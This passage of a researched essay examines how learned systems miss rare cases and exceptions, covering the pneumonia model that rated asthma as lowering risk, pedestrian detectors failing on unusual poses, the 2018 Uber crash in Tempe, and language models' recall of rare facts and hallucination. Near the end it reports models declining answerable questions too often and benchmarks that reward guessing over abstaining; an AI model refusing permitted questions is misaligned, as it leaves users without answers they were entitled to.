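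A trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home would supply that evidence, but Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. They suggested instead randomly choosing which doctors received the model's advice, then comparing how the two groups' patients fared.

*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), a later study by many of the same researchers, used better data. It drew on records of 2,287 patients from five institutions, including some outpatients. It also predicted a broader outcome than death, which included severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock. Under this definition, an asthma patient who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care would count as having a bad outcome. But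 a patient whom doctors treated early enough to prevent respiratory failure could still count as having a good one, so the new definition would probably remove only part of the distortion.

Developers could also train a model to predict what doctors did. In the invented example, such a model would learn that patients with asthma usually go to intensive care. It would reproduce both the precaution, without learning the reason for it, and the doctors' mistakes.

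### How the doctors recognised the error

In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalled that the asthma rule appeared one night and that the team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk for people with pneumonia, but thought the pattern was probably real. They suggested that intensive treatment explained it, and that people with asthma may also watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner.

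Neither of the 1990s articles mentions the rule, so this part of the story relies on Caruana's later accounts. He had worked on the project, and the newer model in the 2015 article found the same association in the records of the 14,199 patients, so the evidence for the pattern is good. The evidence for its cause is weaker because it is the doctors' explanation, and no published figures show how many of the patients with asthma received intensive care.

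The team decided against using its neural networks on patients, although they were the most accurate models. The networks had presumably learned the asthma pattern too. The team knew ways to correct that, but could not find out what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. It chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each variable a visible weight. The AUC for logistic regression was 0.77 instead of 0.86 on one set of records, but only about 0.02 lower than the networks' on the 14,199 patients.

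The worry about other patterns was justified. The newer model adds up a separate risk graph for each variable and for some pairs of variables, so a doctor can inspect each one. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk. Caruana later added heart disease to the list, and slides by Caruana (2022) include an obstructed airway. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive treatment was again the cause, but said this needed further investigation.

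The original rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the doctors could not have found those patterns by reading its rules. The asthma rule was also unusually easy to question because it sounds wrong even to people without medical training. Reviewers could easily miss a false rule that sounded plausible.

Leaving asthma out of the data may not be enough. The 2015 article listed this as a possible fix, but Caruana wrote two years later that removing such variables would not solve the problem. He did not explain why, but other variables in the records, such as wheezing, can carry some of the same information. He preferred to keep asthma in the data and correct the model by hand.

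Whether the rule is an error depends on its use. Caruana pointed out that an insurer estimating how many patients will survive should account for the lower death rate among those with asthma, because the insurer is predicting outcomes under existing treatment. The same prediction is dangerous when a doctor uses it to decide whether to give that treatment.

Similar reversals can occur wherever experts act on a danger before it does harm. If the miners whom D'Agapeyeff described succeeded in keeping dirt out of control units, the maintenance records would show few breakdowns caused by dirt, and a model trained on those records might rate cleaning as not worth the money. A bend that frightens every driver into slowing down may have fewer crashes than a gentler one. Low numbers of breakdowns or crashes are not evidence that the precautions are unnecessary. A miner or a driving instructor could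 explain the precaution in a sentence, though the explanation would not prove that it works.

### Conditions that nobody recorded

The pneumonia database used zero both for normal results and for results missing from the medical record, so 91 per cent of patients had a heart rate of zero. Caruana and colleagues found no recorded heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because everything in that range was coded as normal. Neither a model nor an analyst could tell whether a zero meant a normal heart rate or a missing one.

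Missing test results can also be informative. Most patients had no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can indicate kidney damage, and the model predicted a lower risk for them. Caruana and colleagues took this as a sign that doctors tended not to order the test for people who looked healthy. The model had therefore learned something from the doctors' judgement, although no column recorded how ill a patient looked. But the benefit depends on doctors continuing to order tests in the same way. If a hospital began testing everyone, a missing result would no longer suggest that the patient had looked healthy.

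### What people do not bother to write down

Text also has gaps, because people seldom write down what they expect their readers to know. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, called the mismatch between text and the world reporting bias. They found that web text mentioned people murdering more often than it mentioned people blinking. A program that used these counts to estimate how often things happen would wrongly rank murder as more common than blinking.

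Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that language models partly compensated for reporting bias. The models gave better estimates than raw counts for common things that people rarely mention, but overestimated very rare ones. Paik and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked people which colours they associate with 521 common objects and compared their answers with language models' predictions. The predictions were closer to the distorted frequencies in text than to people's answers. Models trained on images as well as text did better. Both studies tested models several years older than those in use in 2026, so they show that the bias can pass from text into a model, but not how large it is in current models.

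Reporting bias can make rare cases more visible in text. A newspaper is much more likely to report a man lying in the road than a man walking along the pavement. Text may therefore contain warnings that driving footage lacks, but it gives a poor idea of how often they apply. Experts also leave out the obvious in interviews. A police officer who mentions people lying in the road may not think to add that they could get up.

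The table below compares what interviews and learning from data tend to capture.

| Knowledge | Interviewing experts | Learning from data |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules and procedures | Captured directly | Captured from text that states them, or indirectly from people's behaviour |
| Exceptions that experts remember | Captured from a single case | Usually needs several examples |
| Things experts could say but have not said | Often captured after a pointed question or a wrong answer | Captured only if they leave traces in the data |
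| Perceptual and physical skill | Mostly missed | Often captured, given suitable recordings and enough examples |
| Social conventions | Partly captured | Partly captured, and may go out of date |
| Reasons and causes | Captured as far as experts understand them | Not established by associations alone |
| Conditions that nobody recorded | Captured, but usable only if someone records them in new cases | Missed, except where other variables reflect them |
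| Precautions that prevent harm | Captured if experts mention them | May make a danger look harmless in records of outcomes |
| Obvious facts | Often left unsaid | Scarce in text, more common in images |

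## Unusual pedestrian and cyclist poses

Drivers mostly cannot explain in an interview how they recognise a person, but cameras can record what drivers see, so developers train pedestrian detectors on labelled images. A detector can still miss someone whose outline differs from those in its training images. The pose may be too rare in those images, but an unusual pose also often makes a person look smaller or hides part of the body, which could also explain the miss.

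### From an image to boxes and scores

A detector marks each person with a rectangle, called a bounding box, and a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the box is to contain a person. Many detectors start from a set of template boxes. At each position in the image, a neural network scores every template and estimates how to shift and stretch it for a better fit. Several templates usually match the same person, so the program keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. Finally, it discards every box that scores below a threshold.

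The shape of a detector's templates can lower its score for a person with an unusual outline. Developers measure how well two boxes match by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. In training, a template counts as a correct answer if it matches a labelled person well enough, and as background if it matches poorly. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017) gave one street-scene detector nine templates, all 0.41 times as wide as they were tall, and treated any match below 50 per cent as background.

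A person lying across the lane has roughly the reverse proportions. If *r* is the width of an upright template divided by its height, the best match it can achieve with that person's box, whatever its size, is

*r*/(2 − *r*)

When *r* is 0.41, this is only 26 per cent. Even if the training images had included such a person in a close-fitting box, every template would have counted as background, and training would have taught the detector to give him a low score. A crouching person is less of a problem, because if his box is 0.8 times as wide as it is tall, an upright template of the right size can match it by 56 per cent. Detectors that predict boxes directly, without templates, avoid this problem, but a person's outline can still affect the scores they give.

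A detector's score for a person also drops when parts of the body are hidden. Suppose the score is 0.5 when only the head and shoulders are visible, and 0.88 when the legs are visible too. With a threshold of 0.75, the detector finds the person on the open road but misses them when a parked car hides their legs. Someone on the ground may have neither an upright outline nor visible legs.

Cyclists and people pushing bicycles are also difficult to detect because many detectors have separate labels for pedestrians and riders. If the labels compete, a detector might give a woman pushing a bicycle a probability of 45 per cent for "pedestrian", 45 per cent for "cyclist" and 10 per cent for "background". Neither "pedestrian" nor "cyclist" reaches a threshold of 50 per cent, so the program discards the detection, even though the combined probability that a person is there is 90 per cent.

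A lower threshold would keep her, but it would also keep more shadows, bins and signposts, and a car that brakes hard for shadows endangers the traffic behind it. Researchers therefore usually compare miss rates, the share of people present that a detector fails to find, at a fixed number of false detections.

### Tests on falls and risky riding

Huang and Ramanan (2017), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, collected images of scenes that ordinary driving footage lacks. They searched the web for phrases such as "pedestrian fall" and "dangerous bike rider" and added pictures from an existing collection, for a total of 951 images. These showed people tripping, children running in the road, motorcyclists performing dangerous manoeuvres and pedestrians looking at their phones. They used half for training and half for testing.

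A few hundred images are very few for training a detector, so Huang and Ramanan made more with a game engine. They placed four to eight animated figures, tilted at random angles, in front of photographed backgrounds. Many of the results looked implausible, so they trained a second network to distinguish real images from synthetic ones and kept the synthetic images it scored as most likely to be real. They called these images imposters. The detector worked best with about as many imposters as real training images.

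The following miss rates were measured at one false detection per ten images. The first detector was trained on the Caltech collection of ordinary street scenes, and the others had the same design.

| Training images | Miss rate on the unusual images |
|---|---|
| Caltech street scenes | 58.8% |
| Synthetic images | 83.5% |
| Real unusual images | 72.4% |
| Synthetic, then real unusual images | 48.5% |
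| Synthetic, then real unusual images with imposters, then real unusual images alone | 42.5% |

The full procedure cut the miss rate by 16 points compared with training on Caltech. Only about 6 of those points can be due to the imposters, because training on unselected synthetic images and then on the real ones reduced the miss rate to 48.5 per cent. The detector trained only on the few hundred real unusual images did worse than the one trained on Caltech's large collection of ordinary ones, probably because most of the features that identify a person are the same in both sets.

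The comparison does not isolate the effect of pose. The unusual images came largely from the web, while Caltech's were taken from a car, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what web photographs look like. The unusual images also contained more people per image and many more cyclists and motorcyclists. Huang and Ramanan gave no separate results for falls. They reported that their final detector performed poorly on Caltech's ordinary pedestrians, possibly because the people in the two collections differed in size and shape.

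The orchard study by Pezzementi and colleagues separated the poses more clearly. Researchers from the National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) in Pittsburgh drove a tractor through a Florida orange grove and a pickup truck through a Pennsylvania apple orchard. They labelled 76,662 images containing people. For safety, they used mannequins to represent people falling or lying in the vehicle's path. The "unusual" category combined these images with those of people on ladders and made up about one-seventeenth of the orange-grove images and one-sixth of the apple-orchard ones.

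They trained several detectors on images from both places. The figures below are detection rates averaged over several standards of box accuracy and over false-detection rates from one per thousand images to one per ten images.

| Detector | Typical poses | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| RPN+BF, then a leading method for street scenes | 48.8% | 14.0% |
| MS-CNN, another leading method | 59.5% | 19.1% |
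| The researchers' own detector | 62.7% | 41.1% |

All three detectors had unusual poses in their training data, so a total lack of examples cannot explain the gap. The researchers attributed their detector's better result to its separate templates for usual and unusual poses. They chose 20 to fit typical poses, then added five for unusual ones. But they gave RPN+BF the same 25 template shapes and it still detected only 14 per cent, so suitable shapes alone were not enough. The researchers' detector also learned a separate scoring pattern for each shape and used much more of the surrounding scene, and either feature may have helped.

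The amount of training data on unusual poses probably mattered too. A detector trained only on images from the orange grove detected 13.0 per cent of people in unusual poses. One trained only on images from the apple orchard, which had fewer images overall but about twice as many unusual ones, detected 37.6 per cent. However, roughly two-thirds of the unusual test images came from the apple orchard, so familiarity with the place could explain some of the difference. Adding street scenes from Caltech to the full training data reduced the detection rate for unusual poses from 41.1 to 38.1 per cent.

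Size and occlusion also had large effects. RPN+BF detected 59.7 per cent of people who appeared large in the image but 15.7 per cent of those who appeared small. It detected 52.1 per cent of people in clear view and 31.8 per cent of those partly hidden. Weeds hid many of the mannequins lying in the orange grove, so occlusion caused some of the drop in detection for unusual poses. The published results do not compare typical and unusual poses at the same size and visibility, which would have separated these effects.

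Both studies date from 2017, and their detectors are obsolete. The studies are good evidence that unusual poses were much harder for detectors of that time, but they cannot show how often a car in 2026 would miss someone on the ground.

### Ordinary postures with higher miss rates

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* that detectors sometimes do worse on the most common postures than on less common ones, so rarity alone does not explain their errors. They tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. Five were designed for pedestrians, and three were versions of YOLOv12, a newer general-purpose detector.

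The images came with the positions of 17 points on each body, such as ankles, elbows and ears, and whether each point was hidden. A program used this data to work out each person's posture. It classed legs as together if both knees were nearly straight and the legs did not spread apart. It classed arms as straight unless at least one elbow was bent by 90 degrees or more, so the "straight" group included many slightly bent arms.

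The table shows how much higher the miss rate was for the first group in each pair, averaged over the eight detectors at a score threshold of 0.25. The overall miss rate was 22.5 per cent.

| Comparison | Share of pedestrians in each group | Difference in miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Legs together, or apart or bent | 39% and 61% | 6.8 points |
| Arms straight, or at least one bent | 75% and 25% | 4.9 points |
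| Seen from the side, or from behind | 31% and 30% | 6.3 points |
| Seen from the front, or from behind | 39% and 30% | 3.3 points |
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden, or visible | | 21.1 points |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden, or visible | | 12.2 points |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden, or visible | | 4.7 points |

The detectors missed more of the people with straight arms than of those with bent arms, although straight arms were three times as common. They also missed more of the people facing the camera than of those facing away, although facing the camera was more common. Legs held together were the less common posture, but they were not rare, at 39 per cent of pedestrians.

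These shares describe the test images. The detectors learned from other collections, where the proportions may differ, but straight arms are unlikely to be rare in any large collection of street scenes.

Size does not explain the differences either. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the comparisons using only people more than 110 pixels tall, the gaps for legs and arms changed by less than a point. They reported no similar check for occlusion, which could explain some of the gap for legs. If a parked car hides someone's legs, an annotator has to partly guess where the knees and ankles are, and may tend to imagine straight legs.

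A person's outline may affect detection regardless of how common the posture is in the training data. Someone standing with legs together and arms down makes a narrow vertical shape that a detector could confuse with a post or a tree trunk, while spread legs and a bent elbow are distinctive. This would also fit the result for people seen from the side. The study did not test this explanation, but if it is right, collecting more examples of a posture would help less than if frequency were the only cause.

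The score threshold affected how much posture mattered. For the larger general-purpose version of YOLOv12, the gap between legs together and legs apart was 4.6 points when every box counted and 15.7 points at a threshold of 0.75. The model often placed a box around people standing with their legs together but gave it a low score. Further training on pedestrian images reduced the smaller version's gap at the 0.75 threshold from 12.6 points to 6.8. The study did not compare false detections, so it does not show which threshold would be best for a car.

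This study covered only fairly ordinary postures. It had no categories for people lying down, crouching or using wheelchairs, or for unusual cyclists, so its results cannot replace the figures from the orchards.

### People and networks on objects at odd angles

People seldom have trouble recognising a familiar object that has fallen over. Researchers have tested whether networks can do this too by rotating three-dimensional computer models of objects, which changes the angle but not the object.

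Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used 30 models of objects found in traffic, including a school bus and a fire truck. A network trained on ImageNet correctly labelled 83 per cent of pictures of them from common viewpoints. When the researchers chose angles and positions at random, median accuracy per object was 3 per cent. Rotating an object by about 10 degrees sometimes caused an error. YOLOv3, a detector trained on different photographs, also failed on 75.5 per cent of the poses that the first network misclassified.

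The 3 per cent figure exaggerates the effect of rotation, because the random positions also varied the objects' distance from the camera. Many objects were far away and therefore small, and closer ones were more often classified correctly. Training on the difficult poses of the 30 models did not help much with other objects of the same classes. The networks had apparently learned about those particular models rather than what a bus looks like from underneath.

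Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and networks the same test in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They showed pictures of 51 objects, upright and rotated, on a plain background, and offered two names to choose from, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People with unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
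| People shown the picture for 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People shown the picture for 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image-recognition networks, on average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With unlimited time, people did as well on rotated objects as on upright ones. When they were limited to 40 milliseconds, their accuracy was close to that of the image-recognition networks, but they made different mistakes. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because its legs looked like matchsticks, while most people identified it by its overall structure. People who saw a jellyfish only briefly tended to confuse it with a lampshade, whereas the networks recognised its fine patterns.

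Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them, which made the test harder for networks in general. On the other rotated pictures, the five networks averaged 80 per cent and people were nearly perfect, so the gap was real but smaller than in the main figures.

Gemini's result shows that a learned system can recognise most rotated objects. The researchers could not say whether Gemini used a process more like human reasoning or had been trained on different data. Copying the result by adding data would be difficult. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) points out that developers would need a very large number of pictures of unusual poses to match the scale of current training collections, one of which has 300 million images. Rotating existing photographs is easy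 but cannot show the side of an object that faced away from the camera.

Later tests found that models can recognize an image without understanding its orientation. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), many models that process images and text could read a picture upright or upside down, but almost always failed to predict what the upright picture would show after a half-turn. *Seeing Across Views* (2025) reports that turning most of a robot's camera views upside down made stronger models substantially worse at spatial reasoning. Weaker models barely got worse because they had already done so badly with the normal views.

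None of these tests measures how well models detect people on roads. Human bodies bend in ways that rigid objects such as buses do not, and a car's model must fit on its onboard computer and respond within a fraction of a second. Still, the tests make it harder to attribute every failure to size or occlusion by other objects, because Ollikka and colleagues showed each object alone on a plain background.

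### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with a human operator on board to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, obtained the car's records.

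The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, so the car did not fail to notice that something was there. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
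| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

According to the NTSB summary quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, the vehicle's software never correctly classified the victim as a pedestrian. She was crossing at night and walking beside a bicycle, so her outline combined a pedestrian's with a cyclist's. The reports do not give the number of such people in the training data, so they don't show whether the software misclassified her because such cases were rare.

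The wrong label was so harmful because the software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on the label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and so lost the evidence that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road.

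Designers had chosen these rules. If the software had kept her earlier positions when the label changed, it could have estimated her direction even without a correct label. A steady label of "pedestrian" would also have helped, because the software could predict a pedestrian's path from their speed even away from a crosswalk, where it assigned them no goal. Fortune (2019) quoted the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". That omission was serious, but the loss of her earlier positions probably mattered more in this crash, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

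A correct prediction would have left time to act. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and had to build up to that gradually, so a car travelling at 45 miles per hour needed roughly 42 metres to stop. The car was about 50 metres from the woman 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software classified her as a bicycle moving along the next lane.

The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop. Designers worried about false alarms had also programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If maximum braking could not prevent a collision, the software would only sound a warning and slow down gradually, instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

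The operator was supposed to make up for these limits. In its final report, the NTSB found that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down until about one second before the crash. Uber had removed a second operator from its test cars and rarely checked the remaining one's behaviour. The board criticised Uber's inadequate safety culture as well as its software.

The crash is therefore a poor example of a machine discarding knowledge that experts had written down. The classifier's mistakes may have come from its training, but people wrote the rules for crosswalks and changed labels, and the rule that delayed braking. The crosswalk rules did not account for people crossing elsewhere, which any driving instructor would know to expect.

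The situation was not especially strange either. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, and a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a path, although signs told pedestrians not to cross. Three months later, the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day on that stretch of road, which had no pavement. A nearby event had probably raised the number. Designers therefore had reason to expect people there, although the count does not show how many of them crossed the road.

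After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it considered an object's earlier positions and could brake to reduce the severity of a collision. According to Fortune, the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This was Uber's own assessment of a case its engineers had studied in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the software would have handled a different unusual pedestrian.

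## Rare facts and exceptions in language models

Driving footage seldom shows a person lying in the road, but people write about such cases. Developers train language models, which predict the next word or word fragment of a text, on manuals, textbooks, accident reports and medical case reports. The training data therefore includes many exceptions that specialists once dictated to engineers. Others are missing. For example, no medical textbook of the time contained PUFF's rules for lung disease. Even a written exception helps only if the model retains it from training, produces it when a question calls for it, and follows it when it conflicts with a rule.

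Researchers have mostly studied the first two steps with simple facts, such as where someone was born, because they can count how often those facts appear in text. Exceptions are harder to count because each one combines a rule, a condition and a different conclusion.

### How often text mentions a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 per cent of questions with ten such documents and more than 55 per cent of those with 10,000. The count was rough, since only a third of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand contained enough information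 to answer the question.

To test whether the documents caused the difference in accuracy, researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents, but only a little on questions about rare facts, because the first model had answered few of those correctly.

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to do well on questions about rare facts. They expected that collecting more text of the same kind would help little, because facts that were rare in one collection were usually rare in the others.

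BLOOM's scores are now only of historical interest, but newer models still do worse on obscure subjects. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) reports that GPT-5's long answers scored between 0.74 and 0.88 for factual accuracy on well-known subjects and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones. Part of that gap may come from how the answers were checked, because the scores depended on which Wikipedia pages were used as evidence.

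Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on 1,311 questions, such as when a museum was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li sorted the questions into seven levels of difficulty according to which of six reference models, of increasing size, could answer them. The sixth level contained questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered and a model with a trillion parameters did not. GPT-5.5 answered 67.4 per cent of these, and averaged 82.6 per cent over all seven levels. On the seventh level, which contained questions Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to answer, the best models scored 22 to 28 per cent, partly through lucky guesses. Because the levels are based on which questions models failed rather than on how often text mentions a fact, the low scores on the hardest levels are partly a result of the sorting.

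Among open models, a tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points. Newer models were barely more accurate than older ones of the same size. The gain was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the top of the uncertainty range is only about four points a year. By one estimate, in contrast, the number of parameters needed for a given level of general ability halves every three and a half months. Li's explanation is that better methods can compress a skill such as reasoning, whereas a model has to store a fact such as a founding year as it is. If this is right, making a small model reason better is unlikely to make it hold more rare facts.

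### Facts that a model holds but fails to recall

A model may answer a question wrongly even though it has stored the relevant fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested models for this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model a passage that stopped just before the fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. A model that succeeded had, by their definition, stored the fact. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four questions without the passage. Two followed the order of the original text, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

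GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered immediately. When they reasoned first, the failures dropped to 11 or 12 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro's results show where rarity mattered when "rare" facts, from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, are compared with "popular" facts, from the most-visited fifth.

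| Gemini 3 Pro | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning, out of those stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with reasoning, out of those stored | 83.4% | 95.9% |

The passages may have helped the models guess some answers, although the researchers chose facts that were hard to guess. A subject with its own Wikipedia page is also not very obscure. An exception that appears only in one old maintenance manual is probably closer to the questions on Li's hardest levels, and a model may not have stored it at all.

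Recall also depended on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of stored facts in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. When models could pick the answer from a list, they generally had no more trouble with reverse questions than with direct ones. Weaker reverse recall could affect exceptions, because a textbook may state that an underactive thyroid weakens the effect of a cholesterol drug, while a doctor starts with a patient whose cholesterol has stayed high and has to work back to the thyroid.

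Reasoning helps language models answer questions such as where a band first played, though it is not obvious why, since there are no steps to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. The extra computation therefore helped even though the repeated sentence gave no information about the answer, but only up to a point, and real reasoning helped more.

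The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model the related facts it had mentioned in its earlier reasoning, leaving out any statement that gave away the answer. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. But the model sometimes invented these facts, and its final answer was then much more likely to be false.

Reasoning does little to help a model produce facts it never stored. When Calderon and colleagues tested models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had stored but did not recall directly, and only 5 to 20 per cent of those it had apparently not stored. Li compared 30 models with and without reasoning and found an average gain of 2.3 points, but no gain at the hardest level.

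### Looking facts up

Developers can also have a program search a collection of documents and add what it finds to the question, so the model doesn't need to have memorized the fact. Kandpal and colleagues found that this method, called retrieval, made accuracy depend much less on how often the training text mentioned a fact, although the search itself worked somewhat less well for facts that appeared in few documents.

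Systems that look up documents can still do much worse on obscure subjects than on popular ones. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) describes a retrieval system for questions about pictures that answered 74.3 per cent of questions about subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more than 10,000 views a month, but only 41.2 per cent when the page had fewer than 100. A rival system had almost the same gap. People who reviewed 1,200 of the errors found that the subject was missing from the document collection in 26 per cent. In another 12 per cent the search missed an entry that was there, and in 8 per cent the system found the right text but still gave a wrong answer.

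The paper attributes the gap to the collection rather than the system's design. Subjects missing from the collection support this explanation, but they account for only a quarter of the errors, and two designs can share a weakness. The system also had to recognise each subject from a picture, and it was not one of the strongest models of 2026. A model that could search the whole web would probably find more.

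Exceptions are also difficult to retrieve because someone has to know there is something to look up. A question about Dante's birthplace contains the name to search for, but when a patient looks ordinary, nothing obvious prompts a doctor, or a model asked about that patient, to search for an exception to the usual treatment.

### Facts seen once and false statements

A model that lacks a fact may leave it out or make something up. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala argued that models trained in the usual way will inevitably make things up at a certain rate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

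Their example is birthdays. Let *s* be the number of people whose birthday the training data give exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. If every question has at least *m* possible wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99 per cent the model's rate of false statements is at least

*s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

For birthdays, *m* is 364. If *s* is 20 per cent, *N* is 100 million and δ is zero, the model makes false statements at least 18 per cent of the time. The bound could not be much higher, because one training method would keep the rate to about 20 per cent in this case.

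The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It takes all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1 in 364, and is the difference between how often the model produces such answers and how often they occur in real text. Training on cross-entropy pushes δ towards zero, because a model that gave these answers too much or too little total probability could reduce its loss by rescaling their probabilities.

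The proof relates generating statements to sorting true statements from false ones. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones and labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1 in 364. Kalai and colleagues proved that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the error rate of this sorting. For birthdays that never appeared in training, the model has no basis for telling the right date from the others, so about half of these statements are sorted wrongly. Doubling one half gives one, so a well-calibrated model makes false statements at about the rate at which unseen birthdays come up. By the Good–Turing estimate, that rate is close to *s*.

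Facts that appear only once in the training data matter to the theorem because their number indicates how many other facts are missing from it. The theorem therefore does not imply that models get the facts they have seen once wrong, and a model may have memorised all of them.

The argument assumes that the answers follow no pattern, so one person's birthday cannbe inferred from other people's. But many exceptions have reasons. A person or model that had never read that penguins cannot fly might guess it from their small wings and heavy bodies, so the bound does not apply directly to such exceptions. The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users ask about the same things as the text. Kalai and colleagues expect more false statements when these assumptions fail.

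A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. It would be badly calibrated in the sense of δ, because real text gives answers more often than the program would. The bound therefore applies to a model that has had only its first training on text, and developers can avoid it by training the model further to abstain when it is uncertain. The user still does not get the missing fact but does get a warning, which the Garvan system did not give.

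Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep making false statements partly because of how they are tested. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guessed would outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstained. They proposed telling the model that a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence it should have before answering. With *t* at 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points, and guessing raises the expected score only if the model is right more than nine times in ten. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that scores wrong guesses below abstentions.

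Li's test has no such penalty. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5 per cent on it and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9 per cent. Li attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals to answer. A developer who ranked the two by accuracy could easily conclude that the newer model had lost knowledge.

Models can also abstain too often. According to *Know2Guess* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B abstained whenever it should have, but also declined 36 per cent of the questions it was expected to answer. The newer Qwen3.5-9B declined fewer than 6 per cent of those questions and still scored 92 per cent for abstaining when it should. It answered only 48 per cent of the answerable questions correctly, so its ability to abstain appropriately had improved more than its factual knowledge.

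Some larger models now seem to omit rare facts more than they invent them. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured what share of the recorded facts about a subject a model stated, and what share of its statements were correct. GPT-5.4 stated 34 per cent of the facts about the least popular subjects and 47 per cent of those about the most popular, but its statements about the least popular subjects were more often correct (69 per cent, compared with 62 per cent). DeepSeek V3.2 did worse on both measures for the least popular subjects, and only 37 per cent of its statements about them were correct. So the effect of rarity on false statements depends on the model as well as on the training text.

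### Exceptions to generalisations

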